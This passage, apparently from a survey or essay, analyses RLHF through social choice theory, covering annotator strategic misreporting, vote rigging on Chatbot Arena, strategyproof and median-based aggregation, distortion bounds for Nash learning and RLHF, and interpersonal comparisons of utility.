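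An organised campaign has more influence because of its numbers, and its members can share what they know. The nearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated idealised attacks in which the attacker added 20,000 votes and knew which models had written the responses. The promoted model rose by an average of 4 places when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it, and by about 10 when they also voted in comparisons between other models. Votes in those other comparisons work much like burying, since the leaderboard's ratings also come from a Bradley–Terry model, in which every comparison can affect every rating.

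The experiment shows that someone with enough accounts can rig a leaderboard, and a company whose model is on one has an obvious motive. It does not show that anyone has done so, and it measured a change in ranking, which may not carry over to the behaviour of a model trained on such votes. People trying to rig a private training pipeline would also have less control over which comparisons they see. The developer chooses the comparisons, and can use that choice to steer the result even if everyone votes honestly.

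### How much damage one liar can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse methods that estimate each annotator's reward separately before combining the estimates. Each reward is a weighted sum of features, and an annotator lies by labelling as if their weights were different. The researchers show that annotators can manipulate two existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences.

One of these methods chooses the policy with the highest average utility. Suppose that response A scores 0.5 on both detail and warmth, while response B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. Ann cares only about detail and Bob only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A has a total utility of 1 and B has 0.75, so the method chooses A. If Ann pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the reported total for A drops to 0.5 and the method chooses B. Ann's true utility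 then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while Bob's falls from 0.5 to 0. The other method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. If Bob instead gives both qualities a weight of one half, the same lie changes this method's choice from A to B, because Ann appears to be the person worst off under A.

A single liar can destroy nearly all the welfare that the average-utility method would otherwise achieve. The paper proves this with a construction like the following. A hundred annotators care about clarity, with a weight of 0.01 each, and one annotator wants responses to include a certain slogan, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about formatting. Response A scores 0.98 on clarity and zero on the rest. Response B scores 0.01 on the slogan and 0.99 on formatting. Honest reports give A a total of 0.98 and B a total of 0.01. If the slogan's supporter claims to care only about formatting,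 B's reported total becomes 0.99 and the method chooses it. Actual total welfare then falls from 0.98 to 0.01, and it would fall further if B scored lower on the slogan.

The lie works because the method counts one person's large weight as much as a hundred people's small ones combined. Capping the weights doesn't prevent this, because the liar moves an existing weight to a different feature without increasing it.

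Strategyproof methods avoid this problem but can themselves produce very low welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most about $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them, and share a second choice, worth 0.99. Every other response is worth nothing to them. The shared second choice would give a total utility of 9.9, while each favourite gives only 1. Random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, so it achieves about a tenth of the best possible welfare. By Gibbard's result, the only other strategyproof option is to mix in rules that choose between two fixed responses, which doesn't help if the shared second choice could be any of a great many responses.

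This limit is less severe for large groups than it sounds, because the example needs as many different favourites as there are annotators. If a prompt has only five sensible responses and nobody's utility is negative, picking one of the five at random achieves, on average, at least a fifth of the best welfare, however many annotators there are. It is also strategyproof, since it ignores what everyone says. That would be a poor way to train a model, but it shows that the loss doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of annotators.

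### Replacing the average with the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that uses medians instead of averages. It estimates each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons, then takes the median weight on each feature across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers all the medians the data could plausibly support and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

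A median gives people little reason to exaggerate. If five annotators put weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on detail, the median is 1 and the average is 0.6. If the first annotator then claims a weight of −20, the average falls to −3 and the policy would start avoiding detail, but the median is still 1. That annotator could move the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would push it further from what they want.

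That argument covers one feature at a time. To extend it to whole policies, the paper assumes that the combinations of average feature values that a policy can achieve form a box, so that a policy can make each feature as high or low as possible without affecting the others. Then only the sign of each median matters, and nobody can gain on one feature by lying about another. The assumption also rules out the example with ten favourites, which is why the $1/k$ limit doesn't apply to the method.

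This assumption is hard to satisfy for text, because a response can't be both as detailed and as brief as possible. When features trade off, the size of each median matters as well as its sign, and someone who cares mostly about brevity may gain by understating how much they like detail.

Even in a box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors can change the sign of a median. An annotator's maximum gain from lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per annotator, multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the policies that might result. Reducing the square root to 0.5 takes 60 comparisons per person with 15 features, but would take 16,000 with a 4,000-dimensional embedding. The method also requires a record of who made each comparison, which standard reward models don't use.

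The paper also bounds how far the resulting policy's welfare can fall short of the best possible. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of annotators grows, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight. This assumption is reasonable if people's weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose that in the college chatbot example, 80% of users put a weight of −1 on mentioning the Pell Grant and 20% put a weight of 10 on it. The average is 1.2, so mentioning the grant gives higher welfare, but the median is −1 however many people take part. Using the median prevents people from gaining influence by falsely claiming to care ten times as much as everyone else, but it also ignores the strength of preference of people who really do care that much.

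Some people settle for approximate strategyproofness and measure it by the most anyone can gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this approach in automated auction design, where a neural network learns the auction's rules and training penalises it when bidders can gain by lying. The review warns that the search for the most profitable lie often misses it, so a mechanism can appear resistant to lying in training and fail against a better attack. A developer who tests a training pipeline by searching for profitable lies would face the same problem.

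### Voting on each query separately

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it too assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. It treats deployment as a stream of queries, each a choice between two responses, and defines a person's utility from a model as their average utility over these queries.

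The paper proves that a voting rule is strategyproof if people vote on each query separately, voting for a response never makes the model less likely to give it, and the model follows any unanimous vote. Your vote on one query affects only that query, so you can do no better there than to vote for the response you prefer. Your overall utility is an average over queries, so voting honestly on all of them is also best overall. Majority vote on each query is one such rule. Another is random dictatorship, which gives each response with a probability equal to its share of the vote.

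Gibbard's theorem leaves only the second of these when people can have any preferences over the possible outcomes. Here an outcome is a model's behaviour on all queries, and each person's preferences over outcomes must be the sum of their preferences on single queries. Because of that restriction, other rules can also be strategyproof.

The paper then connects this to ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted choices match the recorded ones on average for each feature. If the mix of queries is the same in deployment as in training, the model gives each person the same utility as a simpler procedure that picks one of each query's annotators at random and follows their label. If the labels contain no noise, that procedure is a vote on each query, and nobody can gain by lying. It is random dictatorship if each annotator's share of the labels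 is the same on every query. Each annotator's chance of being dictator is then their share of the labels, which the developer determines by deciding whom to recruit and how much work to give them.

#### Why burying fails here

This result differs from the burying example, in which two liars raised A's probability from 5% to 93%, because the model uses its rewards differently. Suppose the model receives two of the three responses at a time, with each pair equally common, and chooses between them with the probabilities the reward model has learned. If all five annotators are honest, it gives A 40% of the time, B 47% and C 13%. If two of A's supporters bury B, it gives A 40%, B 33% and C 27%. The liars get A no more often than before, and they sometimes get C in place of B, even though they prefer B to C.

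Burying B benefits A's supporters when training pushes the policy hard towards the highest reward, because A then only has to overtake B. Weaker pressure reduces the incentive to bury B but doesn't always remove it. If the policy chooses among all three responses at once with $\beta = 1$, burying B raises A's share from 38% to 43%, but it also raises C's from 11% to 25%. It then benefits only those supporters who value B less than about a quarter of the way from C to A.

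The same difference helps explain why these findings are compatible with those of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The methods they manipulate choose the policy with the highest estimated welfare, which is the extreme case of training to favour high rewards. Their limit of $1/k$ means that strategyproof rules can have very low welfare, not that such rules are impossible. Real chatbots are somewhere between the two settings. They choose from a huge range of responses instead of two, and developers usually train them to favour high rewards, so answering with the learned probabilities gives at best partial protection.

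#### Noisy labels

Noise removes some of this protection. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators sometimes pick the response they like less, especially when they like the two almost equally. The paper treats this as honest labeling and proves that annotators can always do better by choosing as if their preferences were stronger. Exaggerating more always helps them more, but annotators who are already very consistent on every query have little to gain.

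Whether exaggerating counts as lying depends on why annotators' choices are noisy. If annotators pick the wrong response because they rush, someone who "exaggerates" is just being careful, and a developer should welcome that. But the rule still gives careful annotators more influence than hasty ones who care just as much.

#### The cost in welfare

Random dictatorship can be very bad for welfare. Suppose that 90% of people slightly prefer one response, by 1 unit of utility, and 10% strongly prefer the other, by 20 units. The second response is better on average, since $0.1 \times 20 - 0.9 \times 1 = 1.1$, but random dictatorship selects it only 10% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Majority vote never selects it. The paper proves that random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy.

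The losses were smaller in four real datasets of people's choices. The experimenters estimated each person's weights from their choices, then calculated how much of the best possible average utility random dictatorship would lose. They measured utility relative to tossing a coin on every query. The majority margin is the more popular option's lead over the other, averaged over queries.

| People chose between | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
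|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Groups to save in trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. None of the datasets had the pattern that produces the worst case, in which a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees. Still, a loss of a quarter on language model responses is a lot to accept for protection against lies that nobody has yet shown to be common. Some people also fared worse than they would have with a coin toss, which the paper addresses separately by setting minimum levels of individual utility.

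These percentages depend on the experimenters' assumption that people who chose more consistently had stronger preferences. If some people chose inconsistently because they were tired or found the questions confusing, the estimates understate what they stood to lose.

### Why reported intensity invites exaggeration

The 10% who care intensely would be better off if the rule accounted for how strongly people feel. But suppose everyone states the strength of their preference on a scale from 1 to 20, and the response with the higher total wins. Those in the majority have a true strength of 1, but can win by claiming 20. If everyone claims 20, the rule becomes a majority vote and the information about intensity is lost. If only some people exaggerate, the honest ones lose influence to them, which seems worse. With two responses and no other consequences, nobody has a reason to report a weak preference.

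Payments can give annotators and users a reason to report their preferences truthfully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two approaches. One adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. It charges each participant for the loss their report causes others, so overstating a weak preference costs the participant more than they gain. The other, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's, and can reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them.

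Kleine Buening and colleagues regard payments as often impractical, and it is hard to imagine paying a user who clicks on one of two responses mid-conversation. Payments are easier to arrange for paid labellers, who already receive money for each judgment. Peer prediction suits these labellers because they are mainly tempted to save effort, and a modest bonus can outweigh that. It would be less useful against a campaign whose members care more about the model's behaviour than about the bonus.

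Another problem with charging people for influence is that it measures the strength of their preferences by how much they are willing to pay. A student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant may be able to pay less for that information than a wealthier user would pay to avoid a sentence they don't need.

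## What pairwise comparisons reveal about strength of preference

If a developer asks people how strongly they feel, some will exaggerate, so inferring strength of preference from ordinary comparisons would help. RLHF appears to do this already. Each label records only which response an annotator picked, but the Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the reward gap between two responses from how often annotators pick one over the other. A 73% win rate implies a gap of about 1, and 95% implies about 3.

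### When inconsistency measures intensity

Suppose an annotator has utilities $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ for two responses and picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(A)-u(B))\big)$$

The number $\eta$ is the annotator's choice precision. (Most papers call it $\beta$, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.) When $\eta$ is zero, the annotator picks at random. When it is very large, they nearly always pick the response they like more, however slight the difference. In between, we can solve for the difference:

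$$u(A)-u(B) = \frac{1}{\eta}\,\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}$$

If this person judged the same pair many times, the share of times they picked A would show how strongly they prefer it, in units that depend on $\eta$.

The units are comparable across prompts only if $\eta$ stays the same. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise vary and shows that choices then determine only the utility gap divided by the size of the noise. If someone picks A 73% of the time, the utility gap might be 1, or it might be 3 on a prompt where their judgments are three times as noisy. Noise seems likely to vary between prompts, since two long legal answers are harder to compare than two greetings.

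The assumed shape of the noise also affects the inferred gap, mostly for lopsided choices. With logistic noise, a 99.9% win rate implies a gap 6.9 times as large as a 73% win rate does. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is 5.0.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which the inference fails. One pair of responses differs only by an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response almost every time in both pairs because it is easy to identify. Bradley–Terry training would therefore treat the two improvements as about equally large, even though the improvement in medical advice matters more.

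In practice, datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with many comparisons may struggle to get repeated ones from any one user. A reward model therefore learns mostly from variation between people.

### Why indifference and conflict can look the same

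Take two populations, both with $\eta = 1$. In the first, everyone is indifferent between A and B, so A wins 50% of comparisons. In the second, a quarter of people prefer A by 6 units and the rest prefer B by 0.69. The quarter pick A 99.75% of the time and the others pick it 33.4% of the time, so A's overall win rate is

$$0.25 \times 0.9975 + 0.75 \times 0.334 \approx 0.50$$

Bradley–Terry training gives A and B equal rewards in both populations. This is right for the first population, but in the second, A's average utility is higher by $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 0.69 \approx 0.98$.

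The two populations look alike because the logistic curve flattens out. The people who prefer A by 6 already pick it almost every time. If they preferred it by 60, A's win rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its welfare advantage would grow from about 1 to 14.5.

If the chance of picking A rose linearly with the utility gap, the average win rate would follow the average gap. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any other curve, two populations can have identical win rates but different welfare, even with only two responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues, among others, with the earlier observation that anonymous comparisons do not determine average utility. It also explains that Direct Preference Optimization goes wrong because the policy that maximises average utility depends on people's average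 utility gap, while the labels depend on their average choice probability, and we can't calculate one from the other.

The hidden context in the college chatbot example causes this. With the earlier weights (−1 for 80% of users and 10 for the other 20%), mentioning the Pell Grant gives higher average utility. But with $\eta = 1$, the response that mentions it wins only 42% of comparisons, so it gets the lower reward. If developers knew each annotator's income, they could estimate the two groups' preferences separately and see that one group chooses far more consistently than the other.

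*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works out how much influence each annotator has, assuming that utilities are linear in a set of features and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the fitted reward points in the same direction as an average of people's individual feature weights, in which each person counts in proportion to how variable their choices are. People with strong preferences choose consistently, so they count for less.

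Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that a person's influence levels off as they care more. This is milder than their claim that, in the limit, aggregating pairwise comparisons ignores the people who care most. Compared with a person whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1, someone with the same tastes who cares 10 or 100 times as much has about 1.9 times the influence.

Part of the problem comes from forcing annotators to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. A "no preference" button would separate the two populations above, because everyone in the first could press it, but it would not show whether the committed quarter prefer A by 6 units or by 60.

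### Trade-offs between prompts

Pairwise comparisons can be insufficient even when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum consider a developer who has preferences between whole models. They assume conditions under which a model's value to the developer is a sum over prompts of the expected utility of its responses. They prove that no training algorithm that sees only ordinal labels can always pick the model the developer likes best among those the algorithm could produce.

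The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to a question about drug interactions, model 2 gives the better poem, and they are otherwise identical. One possible developer values the better medical answer at 100 and the better poem at 0.2, and so prefers model 1. Another values them at 0.1 and 0.2, and so prefers model 2. Both would label every pair of responses the same way, so the algorithm receives the same data from either developer and selects the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

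This argument doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators, so it would still apply if one annotator were a dictator. It does require a conflict between the prompts, since a model that gave both the better medical answer and the better poem would suit either developer. Such conflicts occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of Direct Preference Optimization and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

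The argument also assumes that the labels contain no noise. If the developer labelled each pair many times and sometimes made mistakes, the error rate could in principle show how much each prompt matters, provided the noise was the same for both prompts. With only one label per pair, that rate can't be estimated. Whitfill and Slocum would instead ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

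### How much welfare a rule can lose

Even if comparisons don't identify the best response, they may be enough to find a good one. Distortion measures how good. The definition below comes from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these utilities in the population. The welfare $W$ of a response or policy is the average utility that people get from it. If a training method $f$ outputs policy $\pi_n$ after seeing comparisons from $n$ people, its distortion is

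$$\text{dist}(f) = \sup_{\mathcal{D}}\; \limsup_{n \to \infty}\; \frac{\max_y W(y)}{\mathbb{E}[W(\pi_n)]}$$

A distortion of 2 means that for some population, the method achieves only half of the maximum possible welfare, no matter how many people submit preferences.

Fixing the range of utilities gives $\eta$ a concrete meaning, as the log odds that someone picks a perfect response over a worthless one. If people make that mistake 1% of the time, $\eta$ is about 4.6. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

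$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning, which trains a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound exactly. For RLHF without a KL penalty, the worst case is at most the square of this expression, and for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$.

| $\eta$ | Picks perfect over worthless | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
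|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Distortion is lowest when people choose least reliably. With unlimited data, noise does no harm, and less reliable choices keep the choice probabilities on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, where win rates follow average utility. If people always pick the response they prefer, their choices don't show how much they prefer it. In that case, even randomized rules have a distortion that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses, and the Borda count has infinite distortion. The bounds in the table do not depend on the number of responses, which matters because a language model can produce any number of them.

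#### Where the limit comes from

The following population shows why no method can do better. There are 100 responses and $\eta$ is 4.6. For 2.3% of people, response A is worth 1 and every other response is worth 0. For everyone else, A is worth 0 and every other response is worth 0.01. The small group picks A 99% of the time and everyone else picks it just under 49% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are even too, so a method can find A only by luck, even though A's average utility is 0.023 and that of every other response is 0.0098.

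The ratio is 2.3, but the loss is only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a high distortion doesn't necessarily mean that people lose much. They lose much more if the group is 38% of the population and the others value their 99 responses at 0.3 each. Every comparison is still even, but A is worth 0.38 on average and the alternatives are worth 0.19.

The guarantee for Nash learning follows from a single inequality. For any utilities $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1,

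$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\left(\tfrac14\,u - \ell\,v\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

Here ¼ is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and $\ell$ is its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every other policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives $0 \le \tfrac14 W(\text{Nash}) - \ell\, W(\text{best})$, so $W(\text{best})/W(\text{Nash})$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the bound above. The response that RLHF favours is only guaranteed to win at least as often as the best response does against a randomly drawn opponent, so the proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which squares the bound.

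These are worst cases. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves a tighter bound that depends on how much people disagree. It measures disagreement as the difference between the welfare if everyone got their own favourite response and the welfare of the best single policy. Nash learning falls short of the best policy by at most that difference multiplied by $1/(4\ell) - 1$, a factor of about 1.3 when $\eta$ is 4.6. If nearly everyone has the same favourite, the loss is close to zero.

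Brodkey and colleagues also ran a test using human ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and measured welfare with held-out ratings. A single Nash policy for everyone had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever group it served worst, relative to that group's own best fixed policy.

### What changes with the KL penalty

Real training also keeps the policy close to the base model. Gölz and colleagues represent this as a limit on the KL divergence and compare each method with the best policy within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\eta$, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

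For example, let $\eta$ be 4.6, and suppose that 96% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. The other 4% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A has an average utility of 0.21 and B only 0.04. But B wins 4.9% of its comparisons against C, while A wins 4.6%, because the few people who value B almost always pick it. If C makes up 99% of the responses in the comparison data, the comparisons against C determine the Borda scores, and B gets a higher reward than A.

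This would be harmless if the policy could choose C, which has the highest reward and the highest welfare. But suppose the base model produces A and B about equally often and almost never produces C. The limit may then let the policy shift freely between A and B but not make C common. In that case, RLHF shifts the policy to B, which delivers about a fifth of the welfare that A would.

The example requires comparison data full of a response that the base model hardly ever gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential loss. In the version of RLHF they study, which clips extreme rewards, the distortion is of order $\eta$, the same order as the optimum, if the comparisons come from the base model's own distribution. Otherwise, in a representative range of penalty strengths, it is of order $\eta B$ up to logarithmic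 factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probabilities in the two distributions.

This greatly weakens the average-welfare case against RLHF. Because $B$ is a logarithm, even a response a thousand times more common in the data than in the base model's output contributes only about 7. Developers can keep $B$ small by having annotators compare the base model's own outputs. They have less control if they reuse a public dataset of other models' outputs.

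### Two comparisons from each person

A developer could also ask each person to judge the same pair twice. In the example with a 50% win rate, indifferent people give the same answer both times in half of cases. In the divided population, those who prefer A by 6 units repeat their answer 99.5% of the time and the rest do so 56% of the time, for an overall rate of 67%. The repeat rate therefore distinguishes the two populations, but only if the second answer is a fresh judgment. Someone who remembers their first answer will probably just repeat it.

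Annotators can instead judge two different pairs, if we assume that their answers are related in some way. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results, both for preferences that are linear in a known set of features. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, while Ge and colleagues (2026) assume that annotators always pick the response they prefer. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough in both settings to determine how many people have each type of preference. A developer could then maximise average utility or a more egalitarian measure, such as the product of people's utilities.

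The second result assumes that people always pick the response they like more, so doubling all of someone's weights changes none of their answers. Their comparisons can show how they trade detail against warmth, but not whether they care about either more than someone else does. In the Bradley–Terry version, the precision of people's choices provides a unit for comparing strength of preference, but only if everyone is equally precise. Otherwise, an annotator who chooses more carefully would appear to have stronger preferences.

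Using this information can also mean giving up an axiom. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still holds with two or more comparisons per person for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other response by majority) no more probability than a uniform random choice would. We can see why by slightly shrinking the 2.3% group in the earlier example. Response A then narrowly loses to all 99 others but still has more than twice their average utility. A rule that maximises welfare must choose A, but the Borda count and maximal lotteries will not.

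### The best of three

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who pick the best of three responses instead of comparing two. It assumes that utilities across the population follow a joint normal distribution, which allows correlations, so people who like one response may also tend to like another. The paper proves that pairwise win rates never determine such a model when there are three or more responses, because infinitely many others fit equally well.

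In the earlier example of "dog", "cat" and "feline", pairwise win rates don't show whether the people who like "cat" also like "feline". If all three have the same average utility, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons either way. But if we ask people for the best of the three, "dog" gets a third of the choices when the utilities are unrelated and nearly half when those of "cat" and "feline" rise and fall together.

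Best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from each person's overall level of utility and the common scale, which no choice can reveal. The overall level stays hidden because adding the same amount to all of someone's utilities doesn't change what they choose. The paper also gives an efficient way to estimate the model from a finite sample.

The assumption of a normal distribution is strong because it rules out a population in which a few people care ten times as much as the rest. The data cannot rule this out, since multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten would leave their choices from any set unchanged.

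Responses also share a scale only if annotators compare them with one another. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own scale. It would therefore still be impossible to weigh Whitfill and Slocum's medical answer against their poem.

### Estimating the average without tracking people

If utilities follow a joint normal distribution, the majority in a pairwise comparison always prefers the response with the higher average utility. Ordinary comparisons then show which response is better on average, but not by how much. Aouad and colleagues base the Sign Estimator on the weaker assumption that people's deviations from the average utilities are symmetric, so that any pattern of deviations is as common as its exact opposite. Under this assumption, the majority still prefers the response with the higher average utility.

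Suppose two responses have the same average utility. For everyone who prefers the first, someone else prefers the second just as strongly, so the win rate is 50%. Raising the first response's average utility raises its win rate above 50%, and lowering it brings the win rate below 50%. The majority therefore always favours the response with the higher average.

Standard training can still get the order wrong under this assumption, because it fits the size of each win rate as well as its direction. The Sign Estimator replaces the usual loss with the number of labels the reward contradicts. Developers can do this without recording who gave which label. In effect, the method follows majorities wherever the reward model can express them, so it comes close to satisfying pairwise majority consistency.

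Like majority voting, the Sign Estimator can also favour what a majority slightly prefers over what a minority strongly prefers. In the Pell Grant example, where preferences are skewed, it would rank the response that mentions the grant lower, just as RLHF does. The same problem arises in an example that Aouad and colleagues use against RLHF, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The first option wins more than half of comparisons however strongly the 30% feel, so the Sign Estimator, which counts contradicted labels, also favours it.

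Developers can partly check the assumption that preferences are symmetric. Under that assumption, majorities always follow average utility and so cannot form a cycle. A Condorcet cycle that persists in a large sample would therefore show that preferences are not symmetric. The absence of cycles would prove little, because preferences can be badly skewed even when there are only two responses, which cannot form a cycle.

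For linear utilities, the Sign Estimator recovers the direction of the population's average weights but not their size. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. With the best earlier methods that were equally general, halving the error took $2^d$ times as much data for $d$ features, or about a thousand times as much for ten.

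Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without making their preferences symmetric. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° under standard RLHF to 41°, which is still large, and the share of comparisons on which the estimate contradicted the population's average preference fell from 12% to 8%. The improvement suggests that the method can help even when preferences are not exactly symmetric, at least if the people who care most are not all on the same side.

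## Comparing strength of preference between people

Suppose a developer knew exactly how strong each annotator's preferences were relative to that annotator's other preferences. For example, improving a response from C to B might matter twice as much to Ann as improving it from B to A. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule has only rankings to work with, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds with cardinal data like these unless we can also compare one person's utilities with another's.

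The trouble is that a person's utility, like a temperature, has no natural unit or zero. If the numbers $u_i$ describe annotator $i$, then $a_i u_i + b_i$ describes them equally well, for any positive $a_i$ and any $b_i$. When utilities replace rankings, IIA requires the collective ranking of A and B to depend only on people's utilities for A and B. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, give a short proof that this makes the size of each gap useless. Say that Ann values A at 10 and B at 0. Multiplying by 0.1 and adding 2 turns these numbers into 3 and 2, which describe her just as well. In general, we can turn $u_i(A)$ and $u_i(B)$ into any other two numbers $s_i$ and $t_i$ in the same order by setting

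$$a_i = \frac{s_i - t_i}{u_i(A)-u_i(B)}, \qquad b_i = s_i - a_i\,u_i(A)$$

Nothing about A and B survives except which one Ann prefers, so Arrow's proof applies as before.

One person's cardinal data consist of comparisons between gaps in preference. Comparing two different gaps takes at least three responses, but IIA restricts a rule to two at a time. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler showed in 1977 that weakening IIA to allow comparisons of gaps within any set of three doesn't help much. With four or more responses, a rule that respects unanimity is still a dictatorship if the collective preference must also be cardinal and must not jump when people's preferences change slightly.

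### Which comparisons allow which rules

Sen's framework generalises this argument. A rule takes everyone's utilities as input, but it must give the same collective ranking whenever two sets of utilities differ only by a rescaling we regard as meaningless. The more we can compare, the fewer rescalings are meaningless and the more rules become possible. The table draws mostly on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* and assumes the rule keeps Arrow's other conditions, including IIA.

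| What we can compare | Rescalings that must not matter | Main rules available |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | Any increasing function, different for each person | Dictatorship |
| Each person's own gaps | $a_i u_i + b_i$ | Dictatorship |
| Levels between people | One increasing function, the same for everyone | Leximin |
| Gaps between people | $a u_i + b_i$ | Sum of utilities |
| Levels and gaps between people | $a u_i + b$ | Leximin, sum of utilities |
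| Each person's gains over a fixed zero | $a_i u_i$ | Nash product |

Leximin ranks responses by how well off the worst-off person is, and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities, which makes sense only if they are all positive. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers in 1977, and Kevin Roberts in 1980, proved many of the results on which rules each kind of comparison allows.

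If two users value response A at 10 and B at 0, and a third values A at 0 and B at 6, the totals are 20 for A and 6 for B. Multiplying the third user's utilities by 10 raises B's total to 60 and makes B win, so adding utilities makes sense only if the users' units are comparable. Subtracting 5 from both of the third user's original utilities changes the totals to 15 and 1, so A still leads by 14. The same subtraction reverses the result under leximin. Before it, the worst-off user has 0 under either response and the next worst-off is better off under A, so A wins. After it, the worst-off user has −5 under A and 0 under B, so B wins.

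Adding utilities is the only option when we can compare gaps in utility between people but not levels, provided that the rule treats everyone alike and always favours a response that benefits somebody and harms nobody. Suppose response A gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, while response B gives Ann 4 and Bob 6. Subtracting 4 from both of Ann's utilities leaves the gaps unchanged, so it cannot affect the ranking. A now gives Ann 6 and Bob 0, while B gives Ann 0 and Bob 6. Only the names are swapped, so the rule must rank A and B equally. The same steps work for any two responses with equal totals. If one response has a higher total, we can lower somebody's utility in it until the totals match. The lowered version ties with the other response, so the original, which is better for that person and worse for nobody, must rank higher.

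When only levels are comparable, a rule that treats everyone alike and does not react abruptly to small changes must judge each option by the person in a fixed position, such as the worst-off or the median. Further conditions, including a weak requirement of equity, lead to leximin. Blackorby and Bossert explain that if both levels and gaps are comparable, these further conditions allow only leximin and rules that agree with the sum except perhaps when totals tie. Maskin showed in 1978 that also ruling out abrupt reactions leaves only the sum.

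Even this much comparison is not enough for some reasonable aims. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that rules must then ignore a range of facts about how utility is distributed. For example, a developer might give extra weight to people who are badly off by adding up the square roots of everyone's utilities. If one response gives two people 0 and 9 and another gives them 4 and 4, the second wins by 4 to 3. Without a fixed zero, adding 100 to all four utilities should make no difference, but it puts the first response ahead by 20.44 to 20.40. A rule of this kind therefore also needs a meaningful zero.

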